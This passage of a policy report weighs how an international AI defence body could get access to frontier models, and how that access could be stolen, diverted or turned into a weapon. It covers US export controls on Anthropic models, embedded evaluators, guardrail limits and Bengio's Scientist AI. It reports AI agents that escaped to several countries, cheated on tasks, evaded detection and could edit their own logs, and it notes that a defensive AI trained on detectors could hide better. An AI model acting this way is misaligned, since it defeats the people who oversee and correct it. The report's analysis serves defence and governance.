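A tester needs an interface without the product's safeguards and permission to run many agents together for a long time, because a model can be far more aggressive without the instructions and software of ChatGPT, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. The tester also has to repeat the tests as the model changes. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview went from three successes in ten attempts to six between two versions.

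The computing for such tests is cheap. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Building a good test network and employing people who can interpret the results cost far more, and permission may be harder to get than the network or the staff.

For most detection and repair work, the body could manage if it could query frontier models before their release and without their safeguards, and run an open-weight model on its own computers for confidential records. Keeping a full set of frontier weights would make the body more independent and let it keep working if a developer withdrew its help, but it would have to guard the weights against theft.

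Once a model has escaped, as in the example of the agent in four countries, giving the body its weights adds less risk than usual, because dangerous copies are already outside the developer's control. The body can run its copy on a closed network to see which hardware the model looks for when it spreads, and to test traps before using them on real servers. The developer and the body would need to agree on the transfer in advance, since they might have only hours to make it.

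The body would depend least on developers if it trained its own frontier models, but this would be very expensive. Training them would be hard to avoid if Bengio is right that safe defensive AI needs a different design from the agents that companies sell. Even then, the body would not know what others had built. To learn about an unreleased model such as OpenAI's prototype, it would need access from the time the developer first uses the model internally.

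## How access could be turned into a weapon, and what would limit that

A defence body with frontier models, rehearsed attacks and a list of unrepaired software flaws would hold much of what an attacker wants. Weaponisation of access means using these models, tools or findings to attack others, coerce them or gain a military advantage. A member state could divert the tools to its own purposes, a spy or an employee could steal model weights, and attackers could exploit flaws that the body had found but nobody had repaired. The body could also use its own power to coerce others. Its defensive AI could escape control, which fits the definition only loosely because nobody would have chosen to attack, but the damage could be the same.

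### Diversion by a member state

The body would depend on its members for staff, buildings and electricity. A state that hosts one of the body's laboratories could seize it in a crisis. A state could also quietly ask the staff it has sent for tools, or ask them to look for flaws in the software that a rival's power stations use. Such a search might seem innocent, because the body would have good reason to examine the same software to protect it.

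Something similar happened to UNSCOM, the Security Council's special commission on Iraq's weapons. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so the inspectors needed intelligence, but the UN has no intelligence service. Governments lent the commission many of its experts, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. From 1996, with the approval of the commission's leaders, the inspectors also listened to the communications of Iraqi units they suspected of moving hidden material. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, later said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping that year and shared little of what it collected.

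In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported another operation, which the commission had not approved. According to the newspaper, American intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras and used them to listen to the Iraqi military. The report relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, so outsiders could not check every detail.

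By then the inspections had ended. Iraq had stopped cooperating during 1998, and the United States and the United Kingdom bombed it that December. The targets included Saddam Hussein's personal security forces, whose communications had interested the inspectors. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission that employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, so the spying didn't cause the breakdown by itself. But Iraq's accusation that the inspectors were spying turned out to be partly true.

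The defence body could easily end up in the same position. To find a rogue agent, it might ask hospitals and network operators in many countries to install monitoring software. Software that reads a hospital's traffic for signs of an AI agent can also read it for other purposes, and the state that supplied the software could add a hidden channel. As in Iraq, the approved monitoring would provide cover for any unapproved use.

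### Theft, leaks, coercion and escape

An employee with access to the weights could copy them, and background checks can reduce this risk but not remove it. An attack in the autumn of 2001 may have come from inside a US defence programme. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

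A leak of findings can be harmful even if the models stay secure. The US National Security Agency discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote a program called EternalBlue to exploit it. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the program in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. The attack disrupted hospitals across England, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea for it.

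The body itself could coerce governments without openly threatening them. A government whose ports and banks depend on AI would hesitate to quarrel with an organisation that could disable its systems. The body could also put pressure on a government by delaying a warning about a flaw or choosing when to make a public accusation. If it had the best models, it might be able to stop others from building their own, a danger that Bengio associated in 2024 with whoever controls the first superhuman AI. It could use its mandate as an excuse by classifying any competitor's model as dangerous.

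Bengio's fear that operators could lose control of a defensive AI looks more realistic after the incidents of 2026. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he points out that the agents tried to evade detection while cheating on their tasks. A defensive AI trained against the body's own detectors would have learned how they work, so if it escaped, it could be harder to find than an ordinary rogue AI.

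### What makes a tool defensive

One test of a tool's danger is what a thief could do with it. A software fix is of little use to a thief once everybody has installed it, but a program that breaks into hospital networks is very useful. A second test is whose machines the tool acts on. Hospital staff can install a monitor on their own network without affecting anyone else, but a program that acts on other people's machines without permission is an attack tool, even if its owner means well. A tool can pass the second test and fail the first. For example, an AI attacker that the body runs only on a simulated network harms nobody there, but a thief could use it against a real network.

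Even a tool that passes both tests can alarm other countries. If one country's networks become almost impossible to break into, that country can attack others with less fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union worried about missile defences for the same reason, and agreed to limit them in 1972.

Political scientists call the problem the security dilemma. A state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another state, which responds in kind, and both may end up less safe although neither wanted a conflict. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on two conditions: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether others can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. They combine as follows:

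| | Others can tell attack from defence | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Aggression is tempting, but preparations for it give others a warning | The most dangerous case: each side has reason to arm or strike first |
| Defence has the advantage | The safest case | Suspicion remains, but each side can protect itself without threatening others much |

Jervis was writing about armies and nuclear weapons, and soldiers can at least count tanks and see where they are. But the same AI model can write code to repair software or to attack it, so others would have to judge it by the rules governing its use and the records of that use. How difficult this is varies among the tools the body would most likely want.

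### A system that finds software flaws

Until somebody repairs a software flaw, knowledge of it is useful for both protection and attack. The danger therefore depends on how many unrepaired flaws the body knows about at any time. If it finds flaws at a steady rate, then:

**stock of unrepaired flaws = flaws found per day × average days until repair**

Suppose, for illustration, that the body's model finds ten serious flaws a day and the average repair takes 60 days, including the time users need to install it. The body then holds about 600 working ways to break into other people's computers. Cutting the repair time to ten days reduces that number to 100. A better model increases it unless repairs also become faster. Fast repairs favour the defence because a stolen list of flaws soon becomes useless.

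Outsiders would also want to know whether the body keeps some flaws for itself. It could publish a coded fingerprint of each flaw on the day of discovery and reveal the flaw after the repair. Anyone could then check how long the body had waited to reveal a flaw, but not whether it had registered every flaw. A complete record of the model's searches, open to independent inspection, would help show whether any were left out.

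### An AI that disables other AIs

Vermeer's hunter, which would delete copies of a rogue system, falls into the most dangerous part of Jervis's table. Deleting a rogue system takes the same skills as deleting the AI that runs a rival's air defences or banks. If two countries have such hunters, each may fear that the other will disable its hunter first. A promise to use a hunter only against rogue systems would do little to reduce that fear, because the owner decides which systems count as rogue.

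Limits on where the hunter works would make its purpose easier to recognise. The body could build a hunter that runs only on networks whose operators have installed it, or that needs a cryptographic key from the host country before it can act. It could also build a hunter for one escaped model and destroy that hunter afterwards, rather than keep a general weapon. These restrictions would make the hunter less useful in a country that refuses consent. Because they would be software, a thief with the hunter's weights and enough skill might also remove them.

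### Tests of biological capability

Biological tests measure how much a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Testers may ask the model questions that experts can answer, or compare how well people do laboratory tasks with and without it. Publishing a score carries little risk, but the questions, the model's best answers and the methods for getting those answers can be dangerous.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone who wants a model with that ability, because they can use it to measure their progress. Testers also use elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance, and some of these improve the model for any purpose. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks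 and is now part of some models' standing instructions.

The attacker probably has the advantage here, because developing a vaccine and producing enough of it takes months. It is also hard to tell protective research from weapons work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention depends on that distinction, since it lets countries keep dangerous agents for protective purposes if the types and quantities are justified. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the treaty has no formal inspections and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors exposed. The programme used Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed the United States had a similar programme until he toured American sites in December 1991.

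The United States also did secret work that was hard to classify as defensive or offensive. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it, without dangerous germs, to learn how well it would spread them. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice the purchases. The Pentagon also planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it. The government said all three projects were defensive, and there is a good case for each. But the treaty bans weapons designed for hostile purposes, and some lawyers and arms control experts thought the copied bomb broke it.

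A defence body would face the same dispute over AI, because it would need to build dangerous tools to test its defences against them and would probably keep the work secret. Two months before the newspaper report, the United States had rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the biological treaty. Wasil and colleagues attribute the refusal to concerns about proprietary information. Without such a system, other governments had to take the American explanation on trust.

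The body could reduce the danger by testing a model's knowledge with harmless organisms and publishing only whether the model crosses an agreed threshold. One government could keep the most sensitive questions and run them for the others, which would then have to trust its results.

### Which safeguards stop what

No safeguard covers every route, and some make another route easier:

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | What remains possible |
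|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model | Theft of weights from the body | The developer or its government watches the body's work |
| Secure facilities | Theft and escape | A trusted insider helps, or the host state seizes the site |
| Approval by several parties | Diversion and coercion | The approvers collude, or a needed action comes too late |
| Complete logs | Hidden diversion and unauthorised searches | Someone uses a tool after copying it out |
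| Deadlines for disclosing flaws | Hoarding flaws for attack | Attackers exploit a published flaw that nobody can repair |
| Separating detection from countering | Coercion, and detection as a cover for attack | The two organisations share too little, or too much |
| Several laboratories | Dominance by one laboratory or one rogue AI | Thieves have more places to steal from |
| Non-agentic AI | Escape of a system with its own goals | People misuse its answers |

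Hosting lowers the risk of theft because the weights are kept in one fewer place. But the developer can see what the body asks the model, including which hospital the body is examining and which flaws it has found. The developer's government might order the developer to hand over these records, which would give that state a better chance to divert the findings.

A secure facility could disconnect the computers that hold the weights from the internet and strictly limit how much data anyone may take out. This would suit rehearsals on a simulated network but not live work, because a model without a connection cannot monitor a hospital's network or respond to an attack in progress.

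Approval by several parties could work through a key divided among people from different countries. Suppose there are five of them, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable when the body needs to act:

| Approvals required | Enough corrupt approvers to misuse the tool | Too few reachable approvers to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
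| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five approvers to agree looks like a good compromise, but only if they are independent. Three officials from close allies may all follow the same government, which could then misuse the access on its own. The number of approvals required could also depend on the action. One person might be enough to approve a warning to a hospital, while using a hunter might require all five.

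Logs deter misuse only if the people and AI systems they record cannot change them. OpenAI's agents, for example, could have changed their message board. To prevent this, the body would need to send each entry immediately to computers that its AI systems cannot reach, preferably in several countries. Reviewers would also need to read the logs. A record of every search would have helped UNSCOM's leaders notice odd uses of their own tools, but it would not have revealed antennas that nobody had told them about.

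Security researchers already set disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and only seven if attackers are already using it. The defence body could adopt a similar rule. The rule would be hard to apply to a hospital scanner whose maker no longer updates it, because publication would help attackers and no fix would follow. The body could make an exception if several approvers agreed, and publish the number of exceptions without describing the flaws.

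If detection were separated from countering, the people who look for dangerous systems would have no tools to disable them. A government might admit a detection team if it knew that the team could not attack and would not pass network maps to those who could. The separation would be incomplete, because the detectors need simulated attacks to test their methods and the responders need the detectors' evidence. It would also slow the response when a system is spreading.

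The several laboratories Bengio proposes could check one another by reviewing each other's logs and trying to break into each other's systems. This would work better if the reviewers came from countries with different interests, because reviewers from close allies might overlook an operation that helped all their countries.

### Scientist AI

Most of these safeguards restrict what people and AI systems can do. Bengio's Scientist AI is instead an attempt to remove the goals that might make an AI escape. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets out how it should work.

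Today's language models learn to imitate people's writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI's training would instead start by recording most sentences in the data as claims that a particular person made at a particular time. It would treat a statement as fact only if it came from a source such as a direct measurement or a proof. The sentence "I must survive" would then be evidence about its writer, and the AI would have no reason to adopt the aim.

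A predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given the data. It approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities after the initial ones are updated on the evidence. It can answer directly, or first consider several possible explanations and average over them. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. It would therefore get no reward for manipulating its users, which a system rewarded for pleasing them can learn to do.

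Separate code decides whether to release an answer or let another system act. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the action goes ahead, and how likely it is if nothing happens. The measure is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

**excess risk = log-odds of harm with the action − log-odds of harm without it**

If the excess risk is above a set threshold, the code blocks the action. For example, if an action raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the excess risk is about 2.3 using natural logarithms, so a threshold of 1 would block it.

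A harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if such a predictor underestimated the harm in a coordinated way over many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors that do this are very rare among all possible predictors, and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove a bound on the probability that training produces one, but the proof depends on assumptions about the training and about how rare these predictors are. The approach also needs a method for separating claims from facts, which so far exists only as a list of requirements.

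LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal argument that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people, honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built around the predictor. A member state that took control of a defence body's predictor, or a thief who copied it, could use its honest estimates of which actions would harm a hospital to choose an attack.

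By November 2026 LawZero had published theory but no working Scientist AI. It also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activations at one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn to distinguish random noise from a disturbance that resembles a common training technique. A model might therefore be able to notice when it is in training, which would be a problem for anyone testing models, but the experiment does not show that Scientist AI works. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

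Bengio told *The Guardian* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that if the trusted system is equally intelligent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. One possible reason is that companies want agents that act, which a predictor alone does not do. Somebody would still have to pay to build a predictor at the frontier.

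Guardrails also have mathematical limits. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output of a language model and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. For some rules no such algorithm exists, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must then also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The body therefore could not honestly promise perfect protection under every possible rule, though the proof does not show how often guardrails fail in practice. A strict guardrail may also block defensive work, as commercial safeguards did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems.

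### Secrecy and trust

Bengio wanted the laboratories' research classified so that attackers could not design ways around the defences. Secrecy also hides flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

The security dilemma is a strong reason for openness. Secrecy makes it harder to tell attack from defence, which is one of Jervis's two conditions. A government outside the network would see a group of rivals collecting frontier models and software flaws in closed buildings. It might reasonably assume the work was meant for attack and start its own programme.

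Cryptographers have long designed systems that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. Some defences against AI could work this way. Disconnected backups need no secrecy, and publishing the rules for approving an action does not help an attacker break them. But traps and detection thresholds often fail once an attacker knows them, so the body could keep those secret while they are in use and publish its rules, budget and record of repaired flaws. Outsiders would still need some way to check that the secret part matched the published description.

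Wasil and colleagues found the same conflict between transparency and security in several arms control agreements. They expect countries to accept more transparency about AI if the risks seem greater. The incidents of 2026 may have made governments more willing to accept inspections, but those governments also learned how valuable an AI with hacking skills can be.

Bucknall, Bengio and colleagues asked which areas of AI safety research rival states could share. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. Of the four areas they examined, they judged common protocols and research on verifying claims about AI systems to be less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Their conclusions rest on expert reasoning rather than measurements of how often these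 harms occur, and they do not cover tools that attack or disable other AI systems.

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly contain what the partners already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting weights, without revealing how any laboratory protects its own. Verification can also work with limited information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors whose resolution was capped. An AI equivalent might confirm how much computing power a training run used without revealing anything about the model's design.

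A partner who helps build a verification system could still add a hidden backdoor and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. A rival could therefore help design the software that checks the defence body's logs, even if it never joined the body or saw its models. The rival would have more reason to trust the results, and the body would reveal much less than it would by opening its laboratories.

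Sharing a safety device can also serve the country that gives it away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. This benefited the United States because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safeguards may be harder to share without also sharing capabilities, because a guardrail has to predict harm, and better prediction makes an AI more capable. Bengio wrote in 2024 that sharing general methods for evaluating risks would make everyone safer, but that some research on guardrails would increase the risks if shared.

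### When holding the weights is worth the risk

Suppose the body can already use a frontier model on the developer's machines and has to decide whether to hold the weights as well. Let *b* be the additional harm it would avert each year by holding them, *L* the harm that a leak would cause, and *q* the amount by which holding them raises the yearly chance of a leak. Holding the weights pays only if:

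**q × L < b, or q < b / L**

If holding the weights averts 2 more units of harm a year than hosted access, and a leak costs 100 units, the added yearly chance of a leak must be below 2%. Only the added chance counts. If the developer already has a 3% chance of losing the weights and the body's copy raises the total to 4%, then *q* is 1%, and holding them is worthwhile. The result changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented:

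| Assumption | Harm averted per year | Average cost of a leak | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| The developer also offers fine-tuning and a view of activations | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| One leak in 100 costs 10,000 units | 2 | 199 | 1% |
| The body receives the weights six months late | 1 | 20 | 5% |

The better the hosted access, the less the body gains from having its own copy of a model. Allowing for a small chance of an extremely damaging leak halves the acceptable risk. Waiting six months for a copy could be attractive, since similar open-weight models may be available by then and a thief would gain less, but the body would also lose much of its time to prepare.

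Each additional laboratory that holds a copy raises the total risk of a leak. If each laboratory has an independent 0.5% chance of a leak every year, the combined risk for four is just below the 2% limit, and a fifth raises it to about 2.5%. A fifth laboratory might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough additional harm.

The body could not establish from its own record that *q* is low enough. If the yearly chance of a leak were 2%, it would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without one. It would need nearly 150 years without a leak to be 95% confident that the chance was below 2%, and it might not notice a leak at all. It would therefore have to rely on the judgement of security experts and on tests in which people try to steal the weights.

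The benefit may also be concentrated in a few years. Holding the weights might avert 40 units in one year out of twenty, when a model escapes, and nothing in the other years, which still averages 2 units a year. If the body took the weights only in that emergency and deleted them after a month, it could accept much weaker security. Even if the risk of a leak were 6% a year, holding the weights for one month would add a risk of only about 0.5%. The expected loss would be half a unit, compared with 40 units averted. The body would need the developer's agreement in advance and suitable computers ready.

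The calculation covers only leaks. A member state could divert a hosted model's findings without touching the weights, and a defensive AI could escape from the developer's computers as well as from the body's. The calculation also treats harm as a single number, although the people a leak would hurt may not be the people the weights would protect. It leaves out other states' reactions too. If a rival sees the body's copy as a weapon and builds an AI to disable it, the body may have made everyone less safe even though nobody has stolen anything.

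## Who can give or withdraw access

Most closed frontier models belong to a few American companies, so the defence body would need those companies' permission to test them. During 2026 the US government also began to decide which foreigners could use the most capable models. A neutral body with staff from many countries would probably have had less influence in Washington than the UK's AISI, which belongs to the government of a close American ally and had spent three years testing models with their developers.

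### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group. Days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

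The order came from the Commerce Department. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under these rules, letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The order would therefore have shut out most of the defence body's international staff, even if they had worked in Anthropic's offices.

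The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration involved only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Associated Press (2026), the concern began with a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that did not protect anyone's access.

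The G7 leaders met in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed that the United States recognized frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, as KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models for cyber defence. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

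Later that summer the government lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became generally available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to the administration's request to temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers.

### The dispute over AISI

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic's reason for withholding it is not on the record.

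On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing unnamed sources, Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

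An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. Officials on both sides gave the same account, so the request probably happened. It is less certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, which came three weeks before the report. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request.

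AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of that month's most capable models, before its release, as De Zoete confirmed in the same letter. Washington had therefore not cut AISI off completely. This doesn't contradict the reported policy, because American authorities may have tested Astra first. The two companies may also have behaved differently.

Private American testers seem to have had easier access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September, the day the model was released.

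On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

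How the reversal came about matters to anyone hoping to rely on it. *The Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few international organisations could get a monarch's help. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

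AISI's later work shows that it had extensive access to at least one company's models. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

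### Two permissions

AISI needed permission both from developers, who share models with it under voluntary agreements, and from their home government. The American government used a legal order in June but apparently needed only a request in September. A contract with a developer would give the defence body little security, because the developer may have to obey its government or may prefer not to quarrel with it.

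It might seem safer to make agreements with many developers. Suppose that the body has agreements with *n* developers in one country. Each developer has a chance *d* of ending its agreement in a given year, and the government has a chance *g* of cutting off all of them. If these events are independent, then:

**chance of losing every model = g + (1 − g) × dⁿ**

If *d* and *g* are both 10%, a body with one developer has a 19% chance of losing its access within the year. With four developers in the same country, the chance is still just over 10%, nearly all of it due to the government. Two developers in each of two countries would lower it to 1.2% if the two governments act independently. The real figure would be higher if rival governments restricted access in response to each other, as they might well do.

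The body also needs to know what each leading model can do, and it can learn little about one model from access to the others. In the example with four developers in one country, the body has a 41% chance of losing access to at least one model during the year. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the home government is the main problem.

If American authorities insisted only on testing a model first, an outside tester would lose some or all of its head start before the release, but would still have the months before open-weight models catch up. It gets neither the head start nor those months with a model such as Mythos 5.1, which no foreign organisation may use.

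Several arrangements could make access more dependable. The table shows how each would have fared under the order of 12 June, and whether it would help with access to a Chinese developer's unreleased model.

| Arrangement | Would the body have kept its access after 12 June? | Would it reach an unreleased Chinese model? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | Only if the treaty allowed no exception for national security | Only if China joined and complied |
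| American law with a standing export exemption | Yes, unless the government suspended the exemption | No |
| Access to markets as a condition | No | Possibly, if the developer wanted to sell the model there |
| Embedded evaluators | Not if they were foreign nationals | Only if a Chinese developer invited them |
| Open-weight models | Yes, on its own computers | No |
| A model of the body's own | Yes, on its own computers | No |

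### A treaty or a law

A treaty could require each member state to make its developers give the body access to their models. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, similarly requires its members to pass laws to carry it out, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Because the duty falls on states, a company cannot simply decline an inspection.

A state can weaken such a duty when it adopts the treaty. The American law that carries out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate approved the convention on the condition that no samples collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. An AI treaty with the same two exceptions would not have helped the body on 12 June, because the government justified its order on national security grounds. Even without such an order, the body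 might have to study American models only in the United States.

A more modest treaty could require governments to give the defence body notice before ending its access. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must give 90 days' notice before they withdraw. With 30 days' notice, the defence body could finish its tests and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. A government that thought a model was dangerous would resist any delay, but it might accept one for a few vetted testers if it could still cut off ordinary customers immediately.

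No such treaty is close to being agreed. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to dpa-AFX. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

American law could secure access to American models without a treaty. Congress could require developers to give the body access, and could exempt its staff from export controls. American export rules already offer a partial precedent, since they let suppliers send certain goods and software to the IAEA and to the chemical weapons inspectors without applying for a licence each time. With such a law in place, the body could have continued its work on 12 June while other foreigners lost their access, unless the government had suspended the exemption as well. Congress would have to give up some control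 to a foreign organisation, which it might do if American hospitals and banks clearly benefited.

So far, American policy has relied on voluntary cooperation. Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that lets federal authorities vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release and describes developers' participation as voluntary. Britain has no major AI developer of its own to regulate. Its AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute to shared technical standards.

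### Access to markets

A country with no frontier developer can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there. The EU has gone furthest with its AI Act, a 2024 law on AI that companies supply or use in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a serious risk. To do this, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

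The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Staff of the defence body could in principle serve as these experts, which would give the body some legal backing without a new treaty. But under EU law they would be working for the Commission, and they would need permission to use confidential findings in defences for other countries.

These powers cover models that a company puts on the EU market. They would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, or to the internal prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission may therefore be unable to demand access to the most dangerous models. A company could also respond to strict conditions by releasing its best models in Europe later, or not at all.

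Market pressure also works badly when a developer's home government forbids it to comply. If the US government bars foreigners from accessing a model and the EU fines the company for refusing access, the fine would hurt the company without giving evaluators access, and the company would probably leave the European market.

Macron still sees markets as a source of leverage. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. In June he had told the Americans that nobody would buy their AI if they could switch it off at any moment. The risk of losing customers gives Washington a commercial reason to keep access stable. But the threat to shut out American models is weak if Europe needs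 them, because Europe would suffer too. The threat would be more credible if many large markets made it together and applied it to one model at a time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. These evaluators could see models still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier.

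Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun this work. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted information.

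Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier. A defence body on the same terms would need the developer's approval before it could warn a hospital.

OpenAI's scheme, announced on 16 November, is narrower than Altman's promise. It has agreements with four organisations, each for a specific project:

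- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers, sends six people for four months. They examine whether OpenAI's models do so and whether anyone would notice.
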